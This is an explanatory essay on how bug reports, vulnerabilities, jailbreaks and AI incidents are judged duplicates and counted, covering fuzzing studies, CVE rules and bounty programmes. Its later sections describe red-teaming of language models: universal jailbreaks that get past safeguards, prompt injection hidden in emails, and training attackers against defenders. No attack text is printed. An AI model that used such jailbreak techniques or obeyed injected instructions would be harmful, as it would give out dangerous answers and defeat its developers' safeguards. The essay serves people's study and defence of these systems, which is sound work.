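Klees and colleagues say that what counts as a distinct bug is subjective, and they define it by the fix. Two inputs that crash a program reveal the same bug if one suitably minimal repair stops both crashes. If the repair didn't have to be minimal, deleting `read_header` would make all its bugs count as one. Even with this condition, people could disagree about which bugs are the same, since a single limit on the whole header is a small, sensible repair.

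### How the CVE Program counts

The CVE Program, which issues the standard identification numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities, also counts by fix, though it once relied more on the type of bug. MITRE's archived guide to the older policy, *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions*, split reports that differed in bug type or version and merged those that shared both, so the two overflows in `read_header` would have received one number. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed counting "independently fixable" vulnerabilities instead. A developer can add either length check without the other, so `read_header` would need two numbers under that proposal.

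The same bug can also turn up in several products. Version 4.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), which took effect in August 2024, covers this case in a passage quoted in Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*. An organisation that issues CVE numbers must not assign more than one if the products are vulnerable because they share the vulnerable code. It should assign different numbers if they don't share the code, or if that is uncertain.

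A flaw in a compression library gets one number, even if fifty products have copied the library. If three teams misread the same technical standard and each wrote the same mistake into its own code, the mistakes get three separate numbers.

Assigning separate numbers when in doubt is a sensible default for a public register. An unnecessary second number causes some confusion and paperwork, but if two different bugs share a number, a product's users could believe that a patch for somebody else's code had protected them.

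### Nine bugs and 57,044 crashes

Duplicate reports were a problem for automated testing long before language models began to look for bugs. A fuzzer feeds a program many random or slightly altered inputs to find ones that make it fail, and a single bug may cause thousands of failures. Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 papers on fuzzers and found that only about a quarter counted bugs directly. Most counted crashing inputs after removing duplicates with a rule of thumb.

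Seven of the papers used stack hashes, and another seven used coverage profiles, which record the steps a program takes from one block of code to the next. The fuzzer AFL treats a crash as new if the program took a step that it had not taken in any earlier crash, or missed one that it had taken in all of them. For example, if a program checks whether its input begins with "a" and then crashes either way because of the same bug, AFL can report two "unique" crashes.

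Klees and colleagues tested how far these rules miscount by running two fuzzers, AFL and a modified version called AFLFast, on an old release of cxxfilt, a small tool that makes compilers' encoded names readable. The fuzzers found 57,142 crashing inputs, each unique by coverage. The researchers then built 812 versions of the tool from its later history and ran every input on every version, about 46 million runs. They assigned each input to the change that stopped it from crashing.

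A change can stop a crash by accident, for example by rearranging memory so that an error does no visible harm. So the researchers compiled each version with tools that detect many such errors even when the program keeps running. They also read every change that had stopped a crash to check that it fixed only one bug, and they split one large change into five.

Of the 57,142 inputs, 98 still crashed the newest version. The other 57,044 came from nine bugs, apart from four inputs that stopped crashing for reasons the researchers could not explain. Coverage profiles had therefore overstated the number of bugs more than 6,300 times. Stack hashes of the top three functions did much better, with 595 hashes for the nine bugs, but that is still 66 times too many. The table shows six of the nine:

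| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes shared with other crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Stack hashes also had the opposite problem: about 16% of them belonged to more than one bug. A tool that keeps one input for each hash would therefore sometimes discard the only evidence of a bug. Bug G was the most at risk of being lost, because it had only two inputs and both shared their hashes with other crashes. If the tool kept the other crash each time, G would disappear from the results without anyone noticing. Bug F had 232 inputs but only one hash of its own.

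One method can therefore give a more accurate count than another and still lose more bugs. Going from 57,044 to 595 saves a lot of work, but a developer who cares about rare bugs might prefer to keep some of the extra reports.

The miscounting also affected which fuzzer looked better. AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL, a difference extremely unlikely to arise by chance (p = 10⁻¹⁰). But the difference in actual bugs per run was small and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066).

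The experiment covered a single program, and another reader might have divided some of the repairs differently. That could change the number of bugs from nine to eight or twelve, a small difference compared with 57,044. A different division would matter more for G, because counting it as a separate bug depends on one judgment about one repair.

### When the crash is far from the defect

The location of a crash is a particularly uncertain guide to its cause in an operating system's kernel, where many components share the same memory. In *SoK*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,946 repaired Linux bugs reported by syzbot, Google's system for continuously fuzzing the kernel. Developers made 10.3% of the repairs outside the directory where the crash occurred, and 4.2% in a different subsystem. In one case the kernel crashed while reading options for mounting a disk, but the defect was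 in the code that coordinates security modules.

Crash reports can be grouped correctly even when the crash happens far from the faulty code, as long as the bug always causes a crash in the same place. If it causes crashes in several places, reports of the same bug may go to different teams, none of which is responsible for the faulty code. Bugs that developers fixed outside the crashing directory took a median of 55 days to fix, compared with 33 for the rest, though the study doesn't establish how much of the delay came from sorting reports.

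Symptoms can be misleading in the kernel too. About a quarter of the reports had a mild-looking symptom, such as a warning or a hang, but for 10.8% of those, the fix changed code that affects memory safety. A team that grouped reports by symptom could therefore file a dangerous bug with harmless warnings.

Even the fix is an imperfect criterion, because fixes can go wrong. At least 4.1% of the fixes in the collection corrected an earlier fix. In one case, a developer changed networking code to keep an object in memory longer, but some connections never had such an object, so a second fix had to allow for them. A maintainer who closed every later report in that area as a duplicate of the first bug would have missed the new bug.

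Checking whether one repair stops two crashes also requires a way to reproduce both. Bai and colleagues found that 44.7% of concurrency bugs, which often depend on the exact timing of simultaneous operations, had no reproducer, compared with 22.4% of other bugs.

A compiler translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Some of its worst bugs produce wrong instructions without a crash, so there is no call stack to compare. In *On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a criterion that treats two failures as the same if the same change to the compiler first made them appear.

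Bisection finds that change by repeatedly halving the list of candidates. If there are 4,096 changes between a working version and a failing one, a developer tests the version in the middle, keeps the half that must contain the change, and repeats until they find it, which takes 12 tests. They can do this before anyone has fixed the bug.

The largest test had 1,235 programs that exposed 29 bugs in an old version of the GCC compiler. Zhou and colleagues ordered the programs so that each came from a change as far in time as possible from the changes behind the programs already chosen. A developer who read the first 100 would have found 24 of the bugs on average. But finding all 29 took about 1,027 programs, only slightly fewer than in a random order.

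Most of that delay came from false merges. One large change can introduce several bugs, and changing a setting can expose old ones in unrelated parts of the compiler. False splits also occurred, because a later change may merely open a new route to an existing bug. Zhou and colleagues consider false merges more serious, because a developer would have to read every program in a group to find the hidden bug.

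To address this, they added a second piece of evidence, the smallest set of compiler optimisations needed to trigger each failure. Using both kinds of evidence, a developer would find 27 bugs in the first 100 programs and all 29 after about 176. Two existing methods that analyse the programs and the compiler's behaviour in more detail needed about 453 and 490 programs to find all 29. The other four datasets were smaller, with between five and eleven bugs each.

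To decide which programs truly shared a bug in a newer GCC version, Zhou and colleagues grouped programs that the same later change had corrected. They point out that this can't work before a bug is patched, which is usually when a team most needs to remove duplicates.

### Asking a model what a repair would do

A language model can estimate whether one fix would resolve two bug reports before anyone has written the fix. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) use such estimates in *PROBE* to test how well coding agents find bugs. They collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers had fixed in 20 software projects over 18 months, gave agents the code from the start of that period, and compared the agents' findings with those bugs.

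The criterion for matching findings to the list of known bugs was looser than the one for removing duplicates from the list. A finding matched a known bug if a model judged that fixing the root cause of either one would also fix the other. Two candidates for the list counted as duplicates only if the model judged that they shared a root cause, which removed 44 of the 2,501 candidates.

The two overflows in `read_header` are separate defects, but a limit on the whole header would resolve both, and it is an admissible fix, meaning one that a maintainer could reasonably accept. An agent that suggested this limit after noticing only the long name arguably deserves credit for the long value too. Merging the two defects on the list would still be a mistake, because every agent would then be scored against too few bugs.

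Experts had identified 67 matching pairs in a sample of findings. The model found 97.6% of them on average, and 98.8% of the pairs it accepted were correct. A cheap filter had first removed most of the 17,177 possible pairs, so the whole process cost $5 to $8 per 1,000 findings. All the model's errors over five runs involved the same three pairs, and in each it was debatable whether one repair would resolve both findings.

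A vague report can match two different bugs, so these matches are not transitive. Paina and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on pairs of reports instead of groups. But when they combined ten runs of one model, they chained matches together, which reduced 27,737 findings to 7,472. High accuracy on pairs does not show that 7,472 is close to the true number of distinct findings.

An unmatched finding may still be a real bug. In the main comparison, no agent working through the full set of projects had more than 9% of its findings match a known bug, yet a panel of models judged 84% of a sample of unmatched findings to be real bugs. Most were bugs that the maintainers had not fixed during the 18 months.

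Some systems ask several models whether two reports describe the same bug. In *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, for example, three models vote on crash reports. If each model wrongly merged 5% of pairs of different bugs and their errors were independent, a majority vote would wrongly merge only about 0.7%. But voting helps little when every model finds the same pairs difficult. The errors in *PROBE* suggest that repeated votes from one model have this problem. Different models might have it too, if they all disagree with experts about what counts as one repair.

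### Different rules for different classes of bug

Commercial security tools often use simpler rules. GitLab's software treats two findings as duplicates if they come from the same type of scan, have the same location and share at least one identifier, such as a CVE number, according to GitLab's *Vulnerability deduplication process*. It ignores labels for general classes of weakness, because two findings labelled "hard-coded password" can involve different passwords.

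Requiring the same type of scan sometimes counts one bug as two. When a scan of a project's dependencies and a scan of its packaged containers report the same CVE number, GitLab keeps both findings. Matching reports by a shared identifier is also not transitive. Report A may share one identifier with B, and B may share a different one with C, while A and C have none in common.

A single rule may not suit every class of bug. Losada's *Engineering the Impossible* explains how XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, varies its criterion. If a misconfigured website reveals internal error details on every page, a customer needs only one report, so location should count for little. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser, often needs a separate repair for each input field, so two reports may describe different bugs even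 when they are almost identical except for the field's name.

XBOW divides each finding into its description, the steps to reproduce it, its location and its impact. It turns each part into an embedding, compares corresponding parts and combines the four similarities with weights that depend on the class of bug. For example, two findings might have similarities of 0.95 for description, 0.90 for reproduction, 0.95 for impact and 0.30 for location. If location has a weight of 0.1 and the other parts 0.3 each, the total is 0.87, and a system with a threshold of 0.8 would merge the findings. If location has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the total is 0.49, and the system would keep them apart.

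The weights work as intended only if each part contains the right information. Early versions left web addresses in the descriptions, so location affected the result even when its weight was low. XBOW now removes them from the descriptions. It also replaces user numbers and other variable parts of an address with placeholders, so `/users/1/profile` and `/users/2/profile` count as one place.

To set the weights and thresholds, XBOW had its analysts group real findings, then searched for the settings that best reproduced their decisions. Losada reports that the system reduced the number of findings by about 30%, removed about 90% of duplicates and agreed with the analysts about 90% of the time.

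This is a vendor's account of its own product. XBOW measured agreement on the same data it used to choose the settings, so the agreement figure probably overstates accuracy on new findings. Losada doesn't report how many different flaws the system wrongly merged. If there were none, the other two figures would imply that about a third of the original findings were duplicates. Any wrong merges would mean that part of the 30% reduction came from hiding distinct vulnerabilities.

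Automatic grouping can also leave many duplicates behind. *Chiral Analysis of Smart Contracts* (Xue, 2026) describes a model-based tool that searched one blockchain project for places where related operations behaved inconsistently. Software reduced 201 candidate findings to 101 groups, and a strict automated check accepted 44 of them. Xue then sorted those 44 by root cause by hand and found only 13 distinct issues. The case is small and relies on one person's judgment, but treating the 44 groups as separate issues would have more than tripled the count.

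*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft used people and software to turn thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven researchers then checked the remaining findings by hand. The researchers spent about two days on each project. By 15 November 2026, maintainers had fixed 55 of the reported flaws.

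The reduction from thousands to 99 indicates how much reading the maintainers avoided, but not how much duplication there was, since the checks also removed false alarms. One of the maintainers, who works on the image-processing program ImageMagick, said a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour to understand before work on a fix could begin. A duplicate can take just as long, because the maintainer has to understand it to recognise it as one.

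### Anthropic's disclosure ledger

Anthropic (2026) uses its Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software and publishes running totals. By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them directly from Anthropic without this outside review.

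Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. To avoid helping attackers, it initially publishes only a hash of each finding's details, which lets anyone check later that the details have not changed. Outsiders can't spot duplicates from these hashes, because two differently worded reports of the same bug have unrelated hashes. Even editing a finding creates a new entry, and Anthropic marks the old one as withdrawn.

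The glossary in Anthropic (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that Anthropic later discovered was "the same bug as another of our findings". If a finding repeats an issue already known from elsewhere, the ledger lists it as withdrawn instead. On an individual finding's page, however, a verdict of "duplicate" means that the issue was already known or that someone had reported it separately. The glossary does not specify whether "the same bug" means the same root cause, the same fix or something else.

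In September 2026, the ledger appeared to contain almost no duplicates. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a review for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 2,736 entries, of which two were marked as duplicates, 245 as withdrawn and 202 as fixed.

The 2 November update gave lower totals than a month earlier for reports sent to maintainers, reports that maintainers had acknowledged, and reports that Anthropic had sent directly. Anthropic explained that many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of its other findings, so it had stopped counting them, along with some withdrawn ones. It did not say how many. If it also sent new reports during October, it must have removed more than the totals fell by.

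So Anthropic had identified only two of the duplicates by September. The other duplicates had already gone to maintainers, and the fall in acknowledged reports suggests that maintainers had spent time answering some of them.

Garrity also questioned the true-positive rate that Anthropic was reporting at the time, 91.4%, partly because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because repairs take time, an entry may be withdrawn because of an edit, and a duplicate can describe a real bug. Anthropic's rate, which had reached 94.2% by November, explicitly counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix as true positives, so ten reviewed findings that describe one real bug add ten true positives. The rate is evidence that a reviewed finding is usually real, but it can't be used to estimate how many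 different bugs Claude has found.

Some bugs on the ledger also duplicated other people's discoveries. Garrity found 18 that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and expects more as unreported findings get older.

The ledger can also undercount. At least four of its findings have two CVE numbers each. One of these, in the FreeBSD operating system, has a title that lists two separate memory flaws joined by a plus sign, so Anthropic appears to have counted the two flaws as one finding while the CVE Program counted them as two vulnerabilities. Another, in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, is titled "Heap-buffer-overflow in sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc:827". That file belongs to the tool that detects memory errors, not to FreeRDP, and the tool can report unrelated overflows at the same line.

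## When two red-team findings show the same weakness in a model

If two crashes in ordinary software share a cause, a developer can usually confirm it by changing some code and running both inputs again. A language model has no faulty line to change, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training adjusts together. To test whether two jailbreaks (inputs that get past the model's safeguards) exploit the same weakness, a developer has to retrain the model or add a filter, then see which jailbreaks still work.

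The result is often a matter of degree. Suppose jailbreaks A and B each work on 90% of harmful requests, and C works on 10%. The developer retrains the model on examples of A, after which A works on 5% of requests, B on 40% and C on 50%. It is unclear whether A and B exploit the same weakness, because other training examples might have brought B down to 5% as well.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested several companies' models on harmful requests in five domains, including biology and cyberattacks. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Of 500 jailbreaks designed by an expert, ten were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. This shows that a developer can close a weakness in one domain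 while similar ones remain elsewhere, although the two versions may differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one repair.

Klees and colleagues avoided merging unrelated software bugs by requiring a suitably minimal repair. "Minimal" is hard to define for a neural network. Making a model refuse every request would stop every jailbreak, so all its weaknesses would count as one. The criterion therefore needs a limit on how many harmless requests a repair may block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype filter for which no one found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attacks, but which refused too many harmless queries.

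Developers and researchers disagree about how many jailbreaks one fix can block. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If so, the class would be one weakness under the fix criterion. Both claims could be true of different jailbreaks.

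A developer can still use repairs as evidence that two findings show the same weakness. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes testing patches by editing a newly found jailbreak into several variations and giving one to each of several red-teamers. If a patch based on one variation stops the rest, the developer can reasonably count them all as one weakness. But a patch based on a narrow technique may miss a broad one, even when a patch based on the broad technique would block both. Small edits also mostly test whether a patch covers new wording, which is easier than covering a new technique.

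### Five substitutes for a common fix

Suppose a red team submits two sets of eight findings about one model. In the first set, one technique gets answers to eight forbidden questions. In the second, eight techniques each get an answer to the same question.

| Criterion of sameness | One technique, eight questions | Eight techniques, one question |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt wording | Counts eight | Counts eight |
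| Same technique | Counts one | Counts eight |
| Same harmful outcome | Counts eight | Counts one |
| Same affected model | Counts one | Counts one |
| Blocked by the same safeguard | Counts one if a filter recognises the technique, up to eight if each topic needs its own filter | Counts one if a filter recognises the harmful answer, up to eight if each technique needs its own filter |

Comparing wording helps remove copies. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) collects harmful "skills", packages of instructions that an agent can load. Its 8,414 records contain 7,562 distinct texts, or 7,539 after a program removes trivial differences such as trailing spaces. The benchmark also groups skills that share a structural template, but it does not define "same attack" as a match in exact text, cleaned-up text or template.

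Wording is a poor basis for deciding whether two findings need the same repair. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have patched the exact wordings that circulate widely. The same technique often still works in a new prompt. A developer who treats each wording as a separate weakness could therefore close one finding after another while the technique continues to work.

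Technique is usually the better criterion for deciding what to repair. Anthropic uses it in a 2026 draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Part of the score is breadth, which rises with the number of distinct tasks on which the same technique works. On this kind of scale, the first set would be one broad finding and the second would be eight narrow ones. Narrow findings are not necessarily minor, since Anthropic can raise a jailbreak's rating if it becomes more dangerous when combined with others that have not been fixed.

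But people can divide techniques more or less finely. Timm and colleagues built their jailbreaks from 67 components, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 385 of the 500 that the expert designed. Both methods succeeded most often on the same models and in the same domains, and they conclude that the expert was exploiting the same weak points more effectively. The expert's higher count therefore doesn't mean that the expert found six times as many weaknesses. We can use the comparison to locate where the models are weak, but not to count the separate weaknesses in each domain.

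To discount near-duplicates, they measure how far each pair of jailbreaks overlaps, using the Jaccard similarity of their components and leaving out any that every candidate contains. If *n* jailbreaks are equally successful and every pair has an overlap of ρ, their formula for the effective number of distinct jailbreaks reduces to

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten jailbreaks count as ten if they have nothing in common and as one if they are identical. If each has three components and every pair shares two, then each pair has four distinct components, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5, and the ten jailbreaks count as about 1.8.

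This method needs no cut-off between "same" and "different", but it compares ingredients, and two jailbreaks with no ingredients in common may still exploit the same weakness. It is also questionable as a way to estimate an attacker's costs. Timm and colleagues multiply the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak by a redundancy factor, which would be 5.5 in this example, because they reason that ten scattered successes are easier to find than ten variants of one idea. But their hypothetical attacker tries candidates in random order, so if ten of 1,000 candidates work, the attacker needs the same number of attempts on average whether or not the ten are similar. The redundancy factor is better suited to a developer who wants to know how many repairs to make. Using it has little effect on their main comparison, because other ways of estimating the cost rank the models in the same order.

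Some researchers combine several criteria. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads hostile instructions hidden in content such as an email. It counts each distinct combination of consequence, method and environment (the place that contains the instructions) as one vulnerability. If all the attacks used the same environment, both sets in the table would contain eight vulnerabilities, although a developer might have one technique to block in the first set and eight in the second. *ASPIRE* also counts methods and consequences separately, which shows this difference.

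Knowing which model is affected doesn't distinguish one weakness in that model from another, but it matters when a technique works on several models. Each developer needs its own record because it has to repair its own model, while someone counting techniques should count this one once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that confidentiality agreements may prevent a researcher who reports a jailbreak through one company's bounty programme from telling another company that its model has the same weakness.

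### Measures of variety

A success rate does not show how many weaknesses an attacker has found. In an automated test of 10,000 jailbreak prompts, Anthropic's filters reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. That leaves about 440 successful prompts, which could use one technique or hundreds. Researchers therefore also measure how varied the attacks are.

Self-BLEU measures how many words or short runs of words each prompt shares with the others, so a lower score means more varied wording. Mean embedding distance is the average of one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of prompts, and a higher value means more variety.

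The other two common measures require someone to sort the findings into categories first. If there are *K* categories and category *k* contains a share *p* of the findings, normalised entropy and the Gini–Simpson index are

$$H=\frac{-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k}{\ln K},\qquad D=1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

*H* is 0 when every finding is in one category and 1 when the findings are spread evenly. *D* is the chance that two findings drawn at random with replacement belong to different categories. Entropy gives more weight to rare categories than the Gini–Simpson index, which depends mostly on the common ones.

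Suppose one attacker submits five prompts that use the same technique but have no words in common. Another submits five ten-word prompts that are identical except for one word, which selects a different technique each time. With five possible categories of technique, the scores might be:

| Measure | One technique, five wordings | Five techniques, one template |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, single words | 0 | 0.9 |
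| Mean embedding distance (illustrative) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Normalised entropy | 0 | 1 |
| Gini–Simpson index | 0 | 0.8 |

The first two measures make the first attacker look more varied, although all five prompts may exploit the same weakness. The category measures make that attacker look less varied, but only because someone sorted the prompts by technique. Sorting them by harmful outcome could reverse that result.

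He and colleagues' results show how much the choice of category matters. When Gemini 3.7 Flash and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted as attackers, their methods were about equally varied, with normalised entropies of 0.775 and 0.768. The harmful consequences were much more varied for the larger model, with an entropy of 0.903 compared with 0.593 for the smaller one.

An attacker that succeeds more often can find fewer distinct weaknesses. The system built by He and colleagues normally uses one component to explore new possibilities and another to develop promising ones. With only the developing component, 45.5% of attacks succeeded but revealed just 24 distinct combinations, compared with 40.0% and 81 with only the exploring component.

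In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue that training an attacker to produce varied embeddings does not necessarily produce varied attack styles or risk categories. They instead use a grid with 14 risk categories on one axis and attack styles on the other, and train several attackers to fill its cells. They report covering 27.63% more of the grid than earlier methods. This measure favours their method, since they designed the training to fill the grid. Filling many cells also doesn't necessarily mean finding many weaknesses, because one attack style that works for every risk category fills 14 cells.

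### How training narrows an attacker

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how the variety of attacks changes during training. In three runs, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to attack a smaller Phi model and earned a reward only when an attack succeeded, while the Phi model learned to resist the successful attacks. At regular intervals, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours. Tava calculated the mean embedding distance between attacks for the same behaviour and divided it by its value before training.

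After 12 rounds, the attackers had lost 37% to 39% of their original variety. Over the same period, the share of behaviours for which the first attack worked against the original version of the defender rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Variety did not fall steadily, and in two runs it rose at first, once to 1.66 times its starting level.

Part of the decline may have occurred because training made the attacks longer. Longer attacks tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the decline shrank to between 28% and 32%. The margins of error then included declines smaller than 25%, the threshold Tava had set in advance for a meaningful reduction. Tava also stopped training after seeing intermediate results that met the threshold, which may make the final results look more certain than they are.

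The runs support Wang and colleagues' warning about embeddings. By the end, the first and third runs had lost similar amounts of embedding variety, 36% and 38%. Yet 79% of the first attacker's successes used one category of technique, while the third attacker's were mostly spread over four categories, none with more than 32%. Embedding distance alone would not have revealed this difference. The evidence is limited because a program assigned each attack to the category whose description had the most similar embedding, and nobody checked the labels by hand.

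Counting near-duplicates would have missed most of the narrowing. Tava defined near-duplicates as attacks on the same behaviour with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Their share rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%. As Tava notes, two paraphrases of one template can fall below that cut-off.

### What bounty programmes pay for

A bounty programme has to define a universal jailbreak before it pays for one. In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (2024), Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks, which it defined as jailbreaks that get a model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Participants in the test of its prototype filter had to get answers to all ten questions with one jailbreak, and nobody did. Willison (2025) objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. Eight answers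 out of ten would be enough under the 75% standard that Timm and colleagues use.

Anthropic then opened a revised version of the filter to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, in a challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. During the challenge, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model, and four of them passed every level.

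Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak. It called another "borderline", partly because the participant had to make substantial changes for some questions. The other two got answers to all eight questions, but their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes these two as using several individual jailbreaks. Anthropic paid both advertised prizes and added $25,000 for the two participants who had won neither, including the borderline case.

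The borderline case is another example of the sorites paradox, and where Anthropic drew the line could have decided who won the larger prize.

Paying more for a universal jailbreak makes sense if the prize is meant to reflect danger, because an attacker can reuse it for many purposes. Its value to the developer is less clear, because a single patch might block it, while eight separate jailbreaks might need eight patches and so reveal more about what needs repair. Anthropic did not change its filters during the challenge, so participants could keep using each jailbreak they found. In normal operation, Anthropic could have patched some of them before anyone had collected a full set.

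Duplicate reports also raise the question of how to divide a reward. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in generative AI, splits the bounty for a flaw of medium severity or higher among researchers who report it within seven days of the first submission. Two equally good reports of a $15,000 flaw would earn $7,500 each. If one report is better, the researchers split the amount that the weaker report deserves, and whoever wrote the better one receives an additional payment.

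For a low-severity flaw, 0DIN pays the full bounty for the first report, 50% for the second and 20% for the third, and gives later ones only credit. At the maximum bounty of $500, three reports would cost 0DIN $850. This rewards independent discovery, but it also gives someone a reason to submit the same flaw through several accounts. Splitting one bounty among equally good reports, as 0DIN does for more serious flaws, removes that incentive.

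Under these rules, 0DIN would pay a second full bounty if it wrongly treated two reports of the $15,000 flaw as separate. If it wrongly merged reports of two different flaws, each researcher could lose half the reward, and one who reported more than seven days after the other could lose all of it. 0DIN specifies that its internal database clock determines when reports arrived, but its terms do not define a duplicate. Two researchers who get the same forbidden answer with different techniques therefore can't tell from the rules whether they will share one bounty or each earn a full one.

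### Sending one report to many recipients

Repeated reporting is also a burden when one flaw affects several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they collect different information and use different categories. A researcher may have to fill in several forms about one flaw, because developers apparently seldom share reports with competitors.

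FLARE-AI replaces these forms with one, which has six required fields and up to 30 in total. The software turns the answers into a standard report that other programs can read. Reporters can download the report or send it to the developers, security agencies and incident databases they choose. If they name an affected model, the software adds that model's developer to the recipients.

This reduces duplicated work for one person with one finding, but it doesn't identify when two people have found the same flaw. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so it can't compare a new report with earlier ones. This design protects reporters' control over their findings and avoids a single store of unfixed flaws that attackers could target. However, each recipient has to find duplicates separately, and recipients who forward reports to one another may receive the same report more than once.

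The standard fields should help recipients quickly find earlier reports about the same model and type of flaw. But the types are broad, so two jailbreaks of one model could match on both fields while using unrelated techniques. Recipients would still need to compare the descriptions or try both jailbreaks against the same patch to tell whether they show the same weakness.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would receive jailbreak reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer. They see FLARE-AI as a first step. It can send reports to the CERT Coordination Center, which has long handled software vulnerabilities. A clearing house that kept the reports could match findings across companies. It would need to record the technique, the harmful outcome and the affected models separately, because a developer planning repairs and a government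 assessing what people can extract from a model would group the same reports differently.

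## When failures are of one kind, and when reports concern one incident

Deciding whether several reports describe one event, such as ten newspaper articles about one crash, mostly means checking facts such as the date and place, and there is usually a right answer. To group different events into kinds, someone first has to write the categories, which depend on what the grouping is for.

### Reports and incidents

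The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, stores reports and incidents separately. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines a report as a source document, such as a news article, and an incident as the database's own short account of an event. Each incident has one number, and editors attach every report about the event to it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted more than 3,000 reports of over 750 incidents, about four per incident. Counting reports would therefore measure press interest as well as harm.

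Reports of later developments belong with the original incident. If a local paper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance and a regulator then investigates, the regulator's notice is another document about the same incident. Editors search for matching names, places, systems and distinctive phrases before they create a new incident record. When they can't tell whether an incident is new, Atherton and McGregor tell them to keep the report and ask for a review rather than guess. Fellegi and Sunter's rule sends uncertain pairs to a person for the same reason.

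Some AI systems produce many similar incidents, so the AI Incident Database introduced the idea of a variant. A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has substantially similar causes and harms. If two companies' chatbots each invent a legal citation, the events are not variants of each other because the systems differ, but editors can still link them as related incidents.

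Incidents can also overlap. An editor may record a coordinated disinformation campaign as one incident and one of its fake videos as another, if that video had its own victim or consequences. One report can support both records. Separate records make both incidents easy to find, but an analyst who adds up the incidents may count some harm twice. In the published version of the 2024 paper, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) conclude that some patterns of incidents are structurally ambiguous, so better information about the events would not always settle how to count them.

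The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to group reports of the same incident. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor's data come from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and clusters those about the same event. As in the AI Incident Database, one incident in the monitor can have several articles.

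Software can cover far more news than editors can read, but it may group that news into incidents differently. A lawsuit filed a year after a crash produces articles with new dates, names and vocabulary. A clustering program could easily treat the lawsuit as a new event, while an editor who followed Atherton and McGregor would add it to the crash. A difference between the two databases' totals therefore doesn't show which one records more harm.

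### From transcripts to failure modes

Most failures never reach a newspaper, and developers find them by reading transcripts. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, did this for systems in which several language-model agents work together, for example with one planning a program and another writing it. The result was MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes. They used grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which researchers build categories from the data instead of starting with a list:

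1. **Read transcripts.** Experts read more than 150 transcripts from five systems, which took each of them over 20 hours. Transcripts in the wider study averaged more than 15,000 lines.
2. **Write a note on each failure.** A note might record that a testing agent approved code that did not run.
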